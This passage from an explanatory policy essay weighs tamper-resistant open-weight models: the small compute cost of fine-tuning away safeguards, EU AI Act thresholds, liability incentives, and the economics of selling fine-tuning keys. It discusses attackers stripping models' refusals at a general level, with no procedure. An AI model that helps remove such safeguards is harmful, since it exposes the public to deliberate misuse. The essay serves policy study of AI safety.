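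Removing safeguards takes far less computation than the threshold of a third of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their filtered models used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, so it would have to be roughly 600 times longer to reach the threshold. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix it, because the insurer's fine-tuning takes as little computation as the attacker's, and only the insurer would file the paperwork.

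The threshold also removes one reason to choose a protected model, because a customer with no provider obligations has no provider paperwork to avoid by choosing one. Other rules may still apply to the finished product.

The Act sets stricter requirements for models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 took between 4.2 and 5.8 × $10^{24}$ operations each, which is below the threshold. Newer and larger open models may exceed it.

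Liability may offer a stronger incentive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, can make companies that deploy modified models liable for the harm those models cause, as Gomes notes. Companies would then have a reason to prefer models that keep their refusals after customization, since they could be liable if a chatbot that lost them injured someone. Liability rewards protection against accidents but does little about deliberate misuse, because a criminal who strips a model's safeguards isn't worried about product liability.

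Unless the original developer is liable for what others do with altered copies, she has little financial reason to pay for tamper resistance, which would save her only some reputation. Suppose she is liable, protection drives away a tenth of a business that earns $5 million a year, and a serious misuse would cost her $20 million in damages. Protection is financially worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of that misuse by more than 2.5 percentage points ($500,000 / $20 million). Even if she is liable, she needs a protection that works, and independent tests such as TamperBench have found little that stops a determined attacker.

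A legal requirement for every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, but regulators would have to require something nobody has yet shown how to build, or accept methods like SpecDef that resist attackers by preventing fine-tuning altogether. The requirement would also have to reach developers in other countries. Chinese laboratories supplied 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in the latest week tracked as of December 3, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. US policy is moving away from such a requirement. Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

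### Whether restriction makes things worse

Gomes argues that restricting open models can reduce safety. People who lose access may turn to unapproved tools, come to depend on foreign cloud providers, or move to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case, authorities would see less of what these users do. He cites as evidence a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

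Both examples show people getting around bans, but neither involves a protected model. People can still run a model that resists fine-tuning, so fewer would have a reason to leave it than under a ban. Those who need customization would still have a reason, and they could move to an unprotected model or remove the protection, as Rosati and colleagues warned.

Those customers include people whom commercial providers neglect. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. Gomes adds that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. An organization elsewhere may have to send its data abroad if it can't adapt a model locally.

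Safety research also needs models that people can alter. Hossain and colleagues ran their stress test on downloadable models, and outside researchers couldn't have run it on closed ones. This supports having some open models that researchers can freely fine-tune, but it doesn't require every new open model to be unprotected.

Gomes would rather use hardware attestation to record training runs. That would let developers share weights widely, but it would require suitable chips and agreement between rival governments. It would also let authorities monitor both the insurer's training and the attacker's.

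### Selling the right to fine-tune

Some developers may want to restrict fine-tuning so they can charge for it. With Wang and colleagues' private mask, a developer could release a model for free and sell the key.

Competition limits what a developer can charge for the key. Suppose the insurer reaches 82% accuracy without the key and 92% with it. If each point is worth $2,000 a year, the key is worth up to $20,000 a year. If a free unprotected model reaches 90%, the key is worth only $4,000, and if one reaches 92%, the key is worth nothing. A developer could therefore charge a high price only while her model was clearly better than the free ones, and open models have been catching up with closed ones within months.

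A licence is a simpler way to charge, and it can't leak the way a key can. It can require payment for commercial use without making the model worse, and large companies have reason to comply. An attacker would ignore it, so it protects revenue but not safety. Epoch AI already distinguishes open models with use restrictions from those without, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence.

Developers can also earn money from services around an open model. Mistral gives corporate partners early access to a specialized version of Large 4 and adjusts its safeguards using live monitoring. According to UA.News, Counterpoint analyst Wei Sun says that open models can bring work to a company's cloud services and hardware, but that lasting revenue remains uncertain. A developer who earns money this way wants as many people as possible to adapt the model, because each customized version may need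 somewhere to run. Making fine-tuning harder would reduce both the model's appeal and the demand for that developer's services.
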